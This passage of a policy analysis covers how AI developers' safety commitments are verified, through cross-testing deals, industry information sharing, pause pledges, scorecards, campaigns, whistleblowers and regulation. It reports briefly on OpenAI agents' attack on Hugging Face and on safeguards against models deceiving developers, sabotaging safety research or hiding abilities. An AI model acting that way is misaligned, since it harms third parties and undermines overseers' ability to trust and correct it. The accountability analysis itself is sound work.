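In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies were close to another arrangement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes the talks as unfinished. The agreement would be legally binding and give each company access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. As of early December, there was no public sign that the companies had signed it or that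 other developers had joined.

Under the proposed terms, neither company would keep the other's data. This would make it harder to use the tests to copy a competitor's model. But if the tester deleted its transcripts, nobody could use them to settle a later dispute about a finding. The companies could leave a sealed copy of the transcripts with an outside assessor.

Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would reach more developers. Kumari wrote in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in November 2026 much of the industry's testing still took place inside the companies that built the models.

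### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Developers can also warn each other about problems they have already found. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about three subjects:

- weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as a new jailbreak;
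- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model;
- worrying capabilities, such as an ability that could help someone carry out a serious attack.

The public can read about these categories, but the warnings stay among the members because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each member shares, and the other members may not know either. If Example AI sends no warnings all year, it may have found nothing or kept quiet to avoid embarrassment.

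The Forum could publish how many warnings each member sent and how quickly, without describing the weaknesses. Members could also compare their records when an incident becomes public. If Example AI announces in June that it discovered a theft in March, the other members will know whether it warned them in the meantime.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up, with almost no allowance for what competitors might do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports, such as those METR has reviewed.

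Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would find it harder to do useful safety research. This is the outcome in the two-company example where A takes care, B rushes, and A gets nothing.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time magazine that the change was understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

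The condition also makes a pause least likely when a race is close. Suppose three developers adopt the same rule and their best models are within a month of each other. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however dangerous the models become, and all three could produce the outcome the rule was meant to prevent without breaking it.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a pause by one company would leave the most dangerous work to others, but an outsider can't judge whether it would without evidence about those other developers. A promise that depends on competitors therefore needs a check on them as well as on the company that made it.

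### How to check the condition

Suppose Example AI promises to pause if it is at least six months ahead of its nearest rival. It appears to be eight months ahead based on public releases, but the rival has an unreleased model and is only two months behind. Example AI might pause when its own rule does not require it. Or its managers, who would rather not pause, might cite a rumour of a rival's breakthrough that never happened, and outsiders could not show that they were wrong.

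An assessor with access to two rival companies could compare their unreleased models. But telling a company exactly how close its rival is could tempt it to rush out an unsafe model. The assessor could instead report only whether the gap is larger than six months.

A promise to pause if rivals pause avoids the need to measure anyone's lead, but it can end in deadlock. If A waits for B to stop, and B waits for A, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their promises. They need a common date and someone to confirm that everyone has agreed to it. Example AI could write:

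"On 1 March we will stop all training runs above the agreed size if the assessor confirms by 15 February that both our rivals have signed this promise. We may resume if the assessor finds that either rival was still training above that size on 8 March."

This makes a breach easier to define, although finding a secret training run remains difficult, even with records from the chips.

Mistaken accusations can also break an agreement. Suppose five rivals have all stopped, but each company's monthly inspection has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that it has continued. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in a month is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. An agreement that ended at the first report would probably collapse within a few months even if everyone kept it. It would be more likely to last if the accused company had a week to explain and a second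 inspection were required before anyone resumed. The delay would also give a real cheat more time, so its length should depend on how much progress a company could make while the others waited.

### Amodei's call to slow down together

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed a three-part plan for slowing AI development. Anthropic committed on its own to the first part, agreeing to let embedded assessors into the company. The plan also called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which no company can do alone.

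| Company | Response | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman agreed with the call | To match the pledge on assessors, and support for a standards body and a formal process for disclosing serious incidents to government |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed the direction but said the details needed work | His existing proposal for a standards body |
| SpaceXAI, also known as xAI | Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
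| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination | That each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products |

These responses, reported in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, include no limit on the speed or size of training. A rival could check whether OpenAI had admitted assessors, but not whether any of the four had slowed down as promised, because none had promised a particular pace.

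OpenAI confirmed three days later that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

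According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and help third parties test models before release. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This could make promises easier to compare, since Example AI and its rivals would have to mean the same thing by "tested before release". But none of these tasks would make SAFA responsible for the pace of development.

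*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first sought federal oversight and now plan to model SAFA on FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. But SAFA would start without government oversight, and a developer that disliked its rules could presumably leave.

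Its choice of advisers could also create a conflict of interest. The planners listed METR's head, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, METR would assess developers while its head advised a body those developers had set up.

### What competition law allows

Competition law is usually stricter about agreements between rivals than about decisions that one company makes alone. In the United States, competitors may not agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. An agreement to delay new models could look like a restriction on output, and safety concerns may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe structures.

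The risks below are rough, because a court would look at the details of each arrangement.

| What rivals do | Likely legal risk in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a jailbreak or attempted theft | Low | The warning need not reveal prices or product plans |
| Test each other's released models and publish the results | Low | Customers learn more, and each company still makes its own decisions |
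| Write a common safety standard | Low to moderate | The standard could exclude a competitor without making anyone safer |
| Exchange release dates or details of unreleased models | Moderate to high | Each could adjust its plans to compete less |
| Agree to delay training or releases | High without an exemption | Customers wait longer for better products |
| Refuse to deal with a developer that will not join | High | The refusal could be an illegal boycott |

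A conditional promise is hard to place in this table. If Example AI decides on its own to pause, it has made no agreement with anyone. But if it announces that it will pause as soon as its rivals do, a regulator might see that as an invitation to collude.

The companies and outside commentators disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). An article in Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor deterring developers from working together to reduce risks or taking enough time to vet new models. Both could be right, since Lehane's view is easy to defend for shared tests and standards but much harder for a joint delay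 in releasing models.

A U.S. law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust concerns, but in February 2026 Congress extended it only through September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July, four members of Congress from both parties proposed broader protection for AI companies in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) and a matching House bill. The protection would cover risks from hacking, foreign adversaries, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, according to a supporter's statement published by Capitol Releases.

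Price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would remain illegal. Companies would also have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and prove that they qualified for protection, according to *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Representative George Whitesides's office says the attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption.

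Companies can warn one another about a dangerous model without agreeing to hold it back. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a version of the proposal drafted for the annual defence bill, would also protect companies that exchange information solely to coordinate strategies for reducing these risks through delay.

Outside checks could help companies use such an exemption honestly. Two developers might agree to a 60-day delay because a test found a serious danger, or because neither wants to pay for an expensive upgrade. A court could tell these motives apart more easily if an assessor had recorded the test result before the companies began to talk, and later confirmed that they resumed once they had fixed the problem.

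Claims Journal reported in September, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the proposal had become part of the defence bill. It also said that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. In November members of Congress were still pressing for stricter chip export controls in the same bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even if the exemption passes, it will not protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere.

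### Whether coordination shuts out smaller firms

Leading developers could use safety rules to protect their position. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify. The first round of assessments would leave out many of these developers, as well as Meta. But SAFA's rules could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and by then the leaders would have written the rules.

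The same check also costs a small company relatively more. An audit costing $300,000, the bottom of the estimated range for AAL-1, would take 3 per cent of a start-up's yearly budget of $10 million, but only 0.003 per cent of a $10 billion budget. A pause at a fixed level of capability can also favour the leaders, because newcomers would have to stop at that level while the leaders kept their existing customers.

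One answer is to apply the rules only to models whose capabilities exceed a threshold. A start-up whose model is far below it would then have no obligations, while a small company with a dangerous model would face the same requirements as a large one. This is reasonable, since a stolen or misused model can do the same damage whatever the size of the company that trained it. But this works only if the threshold is set where models become dangerous. If the leading developers set it just below their nearest competitor's next model, it would protect their business whether or not that model was dangerous.

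Smaller firms and open-source developers therefore need a say in setting the threshold, and an outside body should be able to reject one that the evidence doesn't support. Publishing the tests, as Bowman and colleagues recommend, would let newcomers test themselves before paying for an audit. Larger companies could also cover more of the cost through a levy based on spending. Meta would still object, because it can easily afford an audit and opposes the coordination itself.

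## How campaigners, researchers and employees press for checks

Campaigners and academics can compare a developer's promises with what it has published, and make any gap embarrassing or legally risky. They can't order the developer to open its records, and unlike rival developers, they can't press it by threatening to withdraw a matching promise of their own. Employees know more because they work with unpublished information, but they may lose their jobs for sharing it.

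### From a promise to a public complaint

Suppose Example AI has promised to publish a safety report for every new model on the day of release. A campaigner who wants to hold the company to this could take five steps:

1. Pick a promise with a date or a threshold. The release-day promise qualifies.
2. Collect public evidence. The campaigner saves dated copies of the promise, the release announcement and the page where the report should appear, in case the company edits them later.
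3. Publish a score with its rubric, the written rules for awarding points. Example AI might get one point for each report that came out on time. Anyone who doubts the score can apply the same rules to the same evidence.
4. Invite a reply, ideally before publishing. The company may have put the report somewhere the campaigner didn't look.
5. Escalate if the reply is unsatisfactory or never comes.

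The right audience for the last step depends on the campaigner's goal. Journalists can keep asking a developer the same question until its failure to answer becomes news. Investors may worry if breaking a commitment could lead to fines. Legislators can turn a promise into a law, and prosecutors can act if a law already makes the promise binding or forbids misleading statements about it.

Prosecutors can also use evidence that others have published. In August 2026 the attorneys general of several American states wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They based their account of the tests on "public reporting" and warned that they intended to take decisive action (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). This doesn't show that a campaign persuaded them to write.

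### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect the weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They looked for evidence only in what the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363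 (about 76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent. Companies that made no models for generating sound or images got the points automatically, which raised the average. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

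The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports. Companies have good reason to withhold security details that could help a thief, but each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have published something too. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, which is unlikely to help anyone evade it.

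Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent. Membership may not explain the gap, because the members include some of the richest companies in the industry, which can afford more safety staff and more people to write about their work. The scores also don't show that the White House changed any company's behaviour, because a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and especially whether they acted differently because of it.

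### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than one set of promises. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six categories and sent a 35-question survey to each of nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, although not every expert graded every category. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, so this rubric is looser than the one for the White House commitments.

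The table shows the overall results and the grades in two of the categories. The scores use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current Harms | Information Sharing | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes |
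| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

One passage in the Index gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade. None of the nine companies got more than a D+ on Existential Safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

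The Future of Life Institute's survey has led companies to disclose information they had not published. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the previous edition. The evidence can be detailed. One entry in the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) names at least nine groups that tested a model before release and states that none had continuous access for more than three weeks. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Meta and Google DeepMind gave details of their whistleblowing policies. The companies disclosed this in answer to the institute's questions, so these are documented effects of the survey.

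There is much less evidence that the Index has changed how companies develop AI. The 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience. The companies might have retreated further without the scrutiny, but nobody can tell from the grades. xAI stopped answering the survey and fell from a D to an F.

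### Do scorecards reward disclosure rather than safety?

A company can improve some scores without becoming safer. On the White House scorecard, each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. If Example AI already trains its staff to spot insider threats, it could gain those points by publishing a page about the training. A rival with better security that publishes nothing would get none for that indicator. The scorers may also credit a company for one action while it does something else that undermines it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

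The Index has similar problems. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. One indicator also rewards companies for cooperating with the institute by answering the survey, and another rewards them for agreeing with it by endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

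Removing the Information Sharing category hardly changes the order of the companies, which suggests that disclosure doesn't explain most of the grades. When the letter grades are converted back to numbers and averaged over the other five categories, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places, but they were only 0.01 apart before. The other seven companies keep their positions.

That test makes the Index look better than it should, because several other categories also depend on what companies publish. A company without a published safety framework can hardly get a good grade for its framework. Current Harms depends less on disclosure, since it draws on standard tests of released models and on reported incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still lead in that category, but Meta, fourth overall, falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which share less information. Disclosure therefore seems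 to affect rankings most in the middle of the table. Even Current Harms is a poor measure of how carefully a company trains its next model, and the institute treats the test results as a minimum.

The objection is strong enough that a rival shouldn't accept a high grade as proof that a company is careful. Disclosure still gives some help with checking, because a company that publishes a specific statement can later be caught lying. A scorecard would be more useful if it graded disclosure and conduct separately and marked which facts came only from the company.

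Campaigners can use a scorecard even if it measures safety imperfectly. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index that scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. After interviewing people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, the researcher concluded that the index had given social movements clear and newsworthy information.

### Google's missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

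The 2025 campaign against Google concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and the promises Google had made in the Seoul commitments. Google had agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments were involved. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. Its head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that the release was "experimental", according to TIME. Days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

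A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had tested the model before release. According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google did not answer the magazine's direct questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had been involved. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, the company published a short model card, its usual document on safety tests. On 28 April it added details of the tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

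PauseAI is a campaign group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development until advanced systems can be made safe. On 30 June it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, where members staged a mock trial (Loubser, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Islington Tribune). PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands, all narrower than a moratorium. The group wants Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timeline for publishing future safety reports, and name the governments and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

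The group's British branch, PauseAI UK, then made the same demands in its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August with 60 parliamentarians' signatures. Volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. The letter now has 63 signatures, only 14 of them from members of the House of Commons. The rest are from members of the House of Lords, including two bishops, and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

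*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a Google spokesperson's statement that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google told TIME, however, that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, the government institute, only after 25 March, when the model was already public. The spokesperson's statement could easily lead readers to conclude that the institute had tested the model before release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other outside experts.

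This disclosure is the clearest result of the campaign. Google had not answered an earlier media request about government testing. TIME received the letter before publication, and Google gave the information when TIME asked for comment. The letter and the journalist's request probably both contributed to the disclosure.

It is less clear whether Google broke its promises, because the Seoul text sets no date for a report and Google could argue that a late explanation still counts. The campaigners' case is stronger on government involvement, since the company avoided a simple question about it for months. PauseAI similarly claims that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks, but explicitly broke its promise about outside involvement.

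Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group focused on Google because of its proximity, as DeepMind is based in London. That is a practical reason, but people who heard only about this campaign might think Google was unusually bad.

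Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. According to thezvi, Google provided a model card and safety results with the public release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what outside testers found, but identifies the testers only as "specialist independent groups". In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3.

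The campaign plausibly contributed to this. But Google may have had other reasons, since it had also revised its safety framework in September, and new European rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August. Publishing one report on time also falls short of the letter's request for a timeline covering all future models.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. A state law that took effect in January, SB 53, had given campaigners in California stronger grounds for such complaints. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so.

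The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires these safeguards for models that reach its "high" level for hacking risk. The newly released model was the first to reach that level.

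OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had released with the model.

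The two readings require different checks. If high hacking risk alone triggers the safeguards, an outsider needs only OpenAI's announcement of the risk level and evidence about the safeguards. If autonomy matters too, the outsider also needs a reliable measure of it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive measure and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't rule out the level of autonomy that would trigger the safeguards, especially since an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of independent work.

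Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth-led campaign group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Even if it was, OpenAI could have clarified the rule before it had a model whose release depended on the answer. Instead, it published its interpretation with the model, so outsiders could not object before the release. Still, an honest disagreement about unclear wording is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a deliberate breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the law required so little that a violation would be "especially embarrassing".

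OpenAI responded to the complaint by defending its interpretation in public and admitting that the wording was unclear. The complaint did not immediately settle whether the company had broken the law. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale use inside the company (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August. The Midas Project's February complaint had identified a weakness that mattered and may have contributed to the rewrite, but the attack and the arrival of a more dangerous model gave OpenAI stronger reasons to act. A link between the complaint and any later legal action against the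 company would be similarly uncertain.

### Employees as sources and campaigners

Neither campaign could see inside the company it criticised. Outsiders have often depended on employees to tell them what happens there. For example, the public learned from anonymous insiders that OpenAI's Superalignment team had received far less computing power than the company had promised.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Sam Altman said publicly that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had already started to change its exit paperwork. Within about a week, the company was releasing former employees from the agreements. The reporting may have sped up a change that was already under way, but the timing still makes the effect of public pressure clearer than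 in most cases.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
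- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found in its 2026 Index that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The best policies let staff report anonymously and covered breaches of a safety framework, but were weak on how the company would investigate. Reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism. They also judged that the conduct of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The letter may have encouraged some companies to write or publish policies, but they also had to prepare for new laws, including ones protecting whistleblowers.

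The fourth demand became important again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, who had been its contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies about their dismissals, and the company replied publicly the next day.

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
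|---|---|---|
| **Reason for the dismissals** | Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was about how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think | An investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information |
| **Contact with outsiders** | Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material | The breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described |
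| **Effect on other staff** | Colleagues may now be afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety groups | The company encourages debate about safety and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

The researchers' statements come mainly from *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (ETV Bharat, 2026) includes OpenAI's full statement. According to *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (Geo News, 2026), the researchers also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model.

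Both sides could be partly right. A researcher might raise a serious concern and also share something that a policy forbids, and the company might enforce the policy more strictly because it dislikes the concern. Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That privacy protects staff, but here it also means the public can't judge the company's version.

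An independent reviewer could read the policy, the messages and the investigation report in confidence. The researchers would have a stronger case if other staff had shared similar material with METR and kept their jobs, and OpenAI would have a stronger case if the messages contained secrets that METR didn't need.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage the conversations that outside assessors rely on. An engineer who doesn't know which remark led to Korbak's dismissal may decide it is safest to say very little. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing examples of what staff may tell an assessor.

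The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had done in September. OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations about five weeks after the researchers' letter. The company had already said on 9 October that it was finalising the contracts and would announce them in the coming weeks, so the researchers' letter did not start the plan, though it may have made the plan harder to abandon.

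### Subpoenas and the campaigners' own accountability

Companies can put pressure on their critics too. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop the company's restructuring.

Calvin said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home in which OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 when the subpoena arrived. Johnston said that OpenAI had asked the Midas Project for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others it had spoken to about the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed in support of Musk's case,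 and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group. Both groups denied that Musk funded them.

If a competitor had secretly paid for the criticism, OpenAI would have had a legitimate interest in proving it. But finding out who funds a group doesn't require a list of every journalist it has talked to, and such a list could expose employees who had spoken in confidence. Even a groundless demand is expensive to fight. For a group with a yearly budget of $300,000, a $30,000 legal bill would use up a tenth of it.

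The subpoenas did not silence these two groups, which both publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later. The effect on others is harder to judge, because there would be no public record if a small charity chose to avoid the subject or an employee chose not to contact such a group.

Kwon's question about funding is still a fair one to ask of any group that grades or accuses companies. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received $10 million from Musk in 2015. The institute gave his company xAI an F in its latest Index, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but readers should know about the connection. They should also know a group's ultimate goal. PauseAI openly seeks a moratorium, which gives Google a reason to suspect that better safety reports would not end the protests, but that goal has no bearing on whether Google published its report on time.

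Some conflicts of interest are harder to see. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, was one of seven experts who graded companies for the 2026 Index. OpenAI had subpoenaed her organisation, and Encode's general counsel had accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety plan. The Future of Life Institute says it chose the panel for its expertise and lack of conflicts. It names the experts but keeps their individual grades confidential.

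A single grader can change a company's grade when its score is close to a boundary. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Assuming all seven experts graded a category, one expert giving OpenAI a B there instead of a C would have raised its average in that category by about 0.14 and its overall score by about 0.024, roughly enough for the higher grade. There is no evidence that Revanur or anyone else graded unfairly. The institute could let readers check this by publishing each expert's grades without names, and by recalculating the results without the grades of anyone whose organisation is in a dispute with the company.

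## What regulators can require and enforce

A regulator with the right powers can demand a developer's records and punish a refusal, while a campaign group can only ask for them. Governments have eight main tools for checking developers' claims, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What it provides | Example | How an unwilling company could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
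| Brokering voluntary promises | A public text that critics can quote | The White House Accord | Ignore the promise |
| Testing models by agreement | Results from the government's own tests | Britain's tests of GPT-5.5 | Decline, or hand over the model late |
| Requiring publication | Statements to compare with the company's conduct | Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 | Write vaguely |
| Punishing false statements | A reason to be accurate | California's suit against OpenAI | Claim less |
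| Protecting whistleblowers | Information from inside | SB 53's ban on retaliation | Dismiss the employee and give another reason |
| Requiring incident reports | Early warning of failures | New York's 72-hour deadline | Read the definition of an incident narrowly |
| Requiring audits | An outsider's conclusion | Yearly audits in Illinois | Hire a lenient auditor |
| Blocking models or fining companies | A cost for breaking the rules | The European Union's AI Act | Fight the decision in court |

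Fines and incident reports work best together, because a regulator can't fine a developer for a breach it never hears about, and a report may achieve little if nobody can act on it.

### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI also tests models with the companies' consent. Government testers don't rely on fees from developers, and they can use classified information about weapons that private assessors can't obtain.

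But they can check only what developers consent to. AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release and could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. It had no legal power to delay either model.

In August 2026, the EU stopped relying on AI developers' consent and began requiring their cooperation. Earlier that year, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, pointed out that from August, developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

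### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two tests. The EU AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and adds stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws.

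| Law | What a large developer must show, and to whom | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
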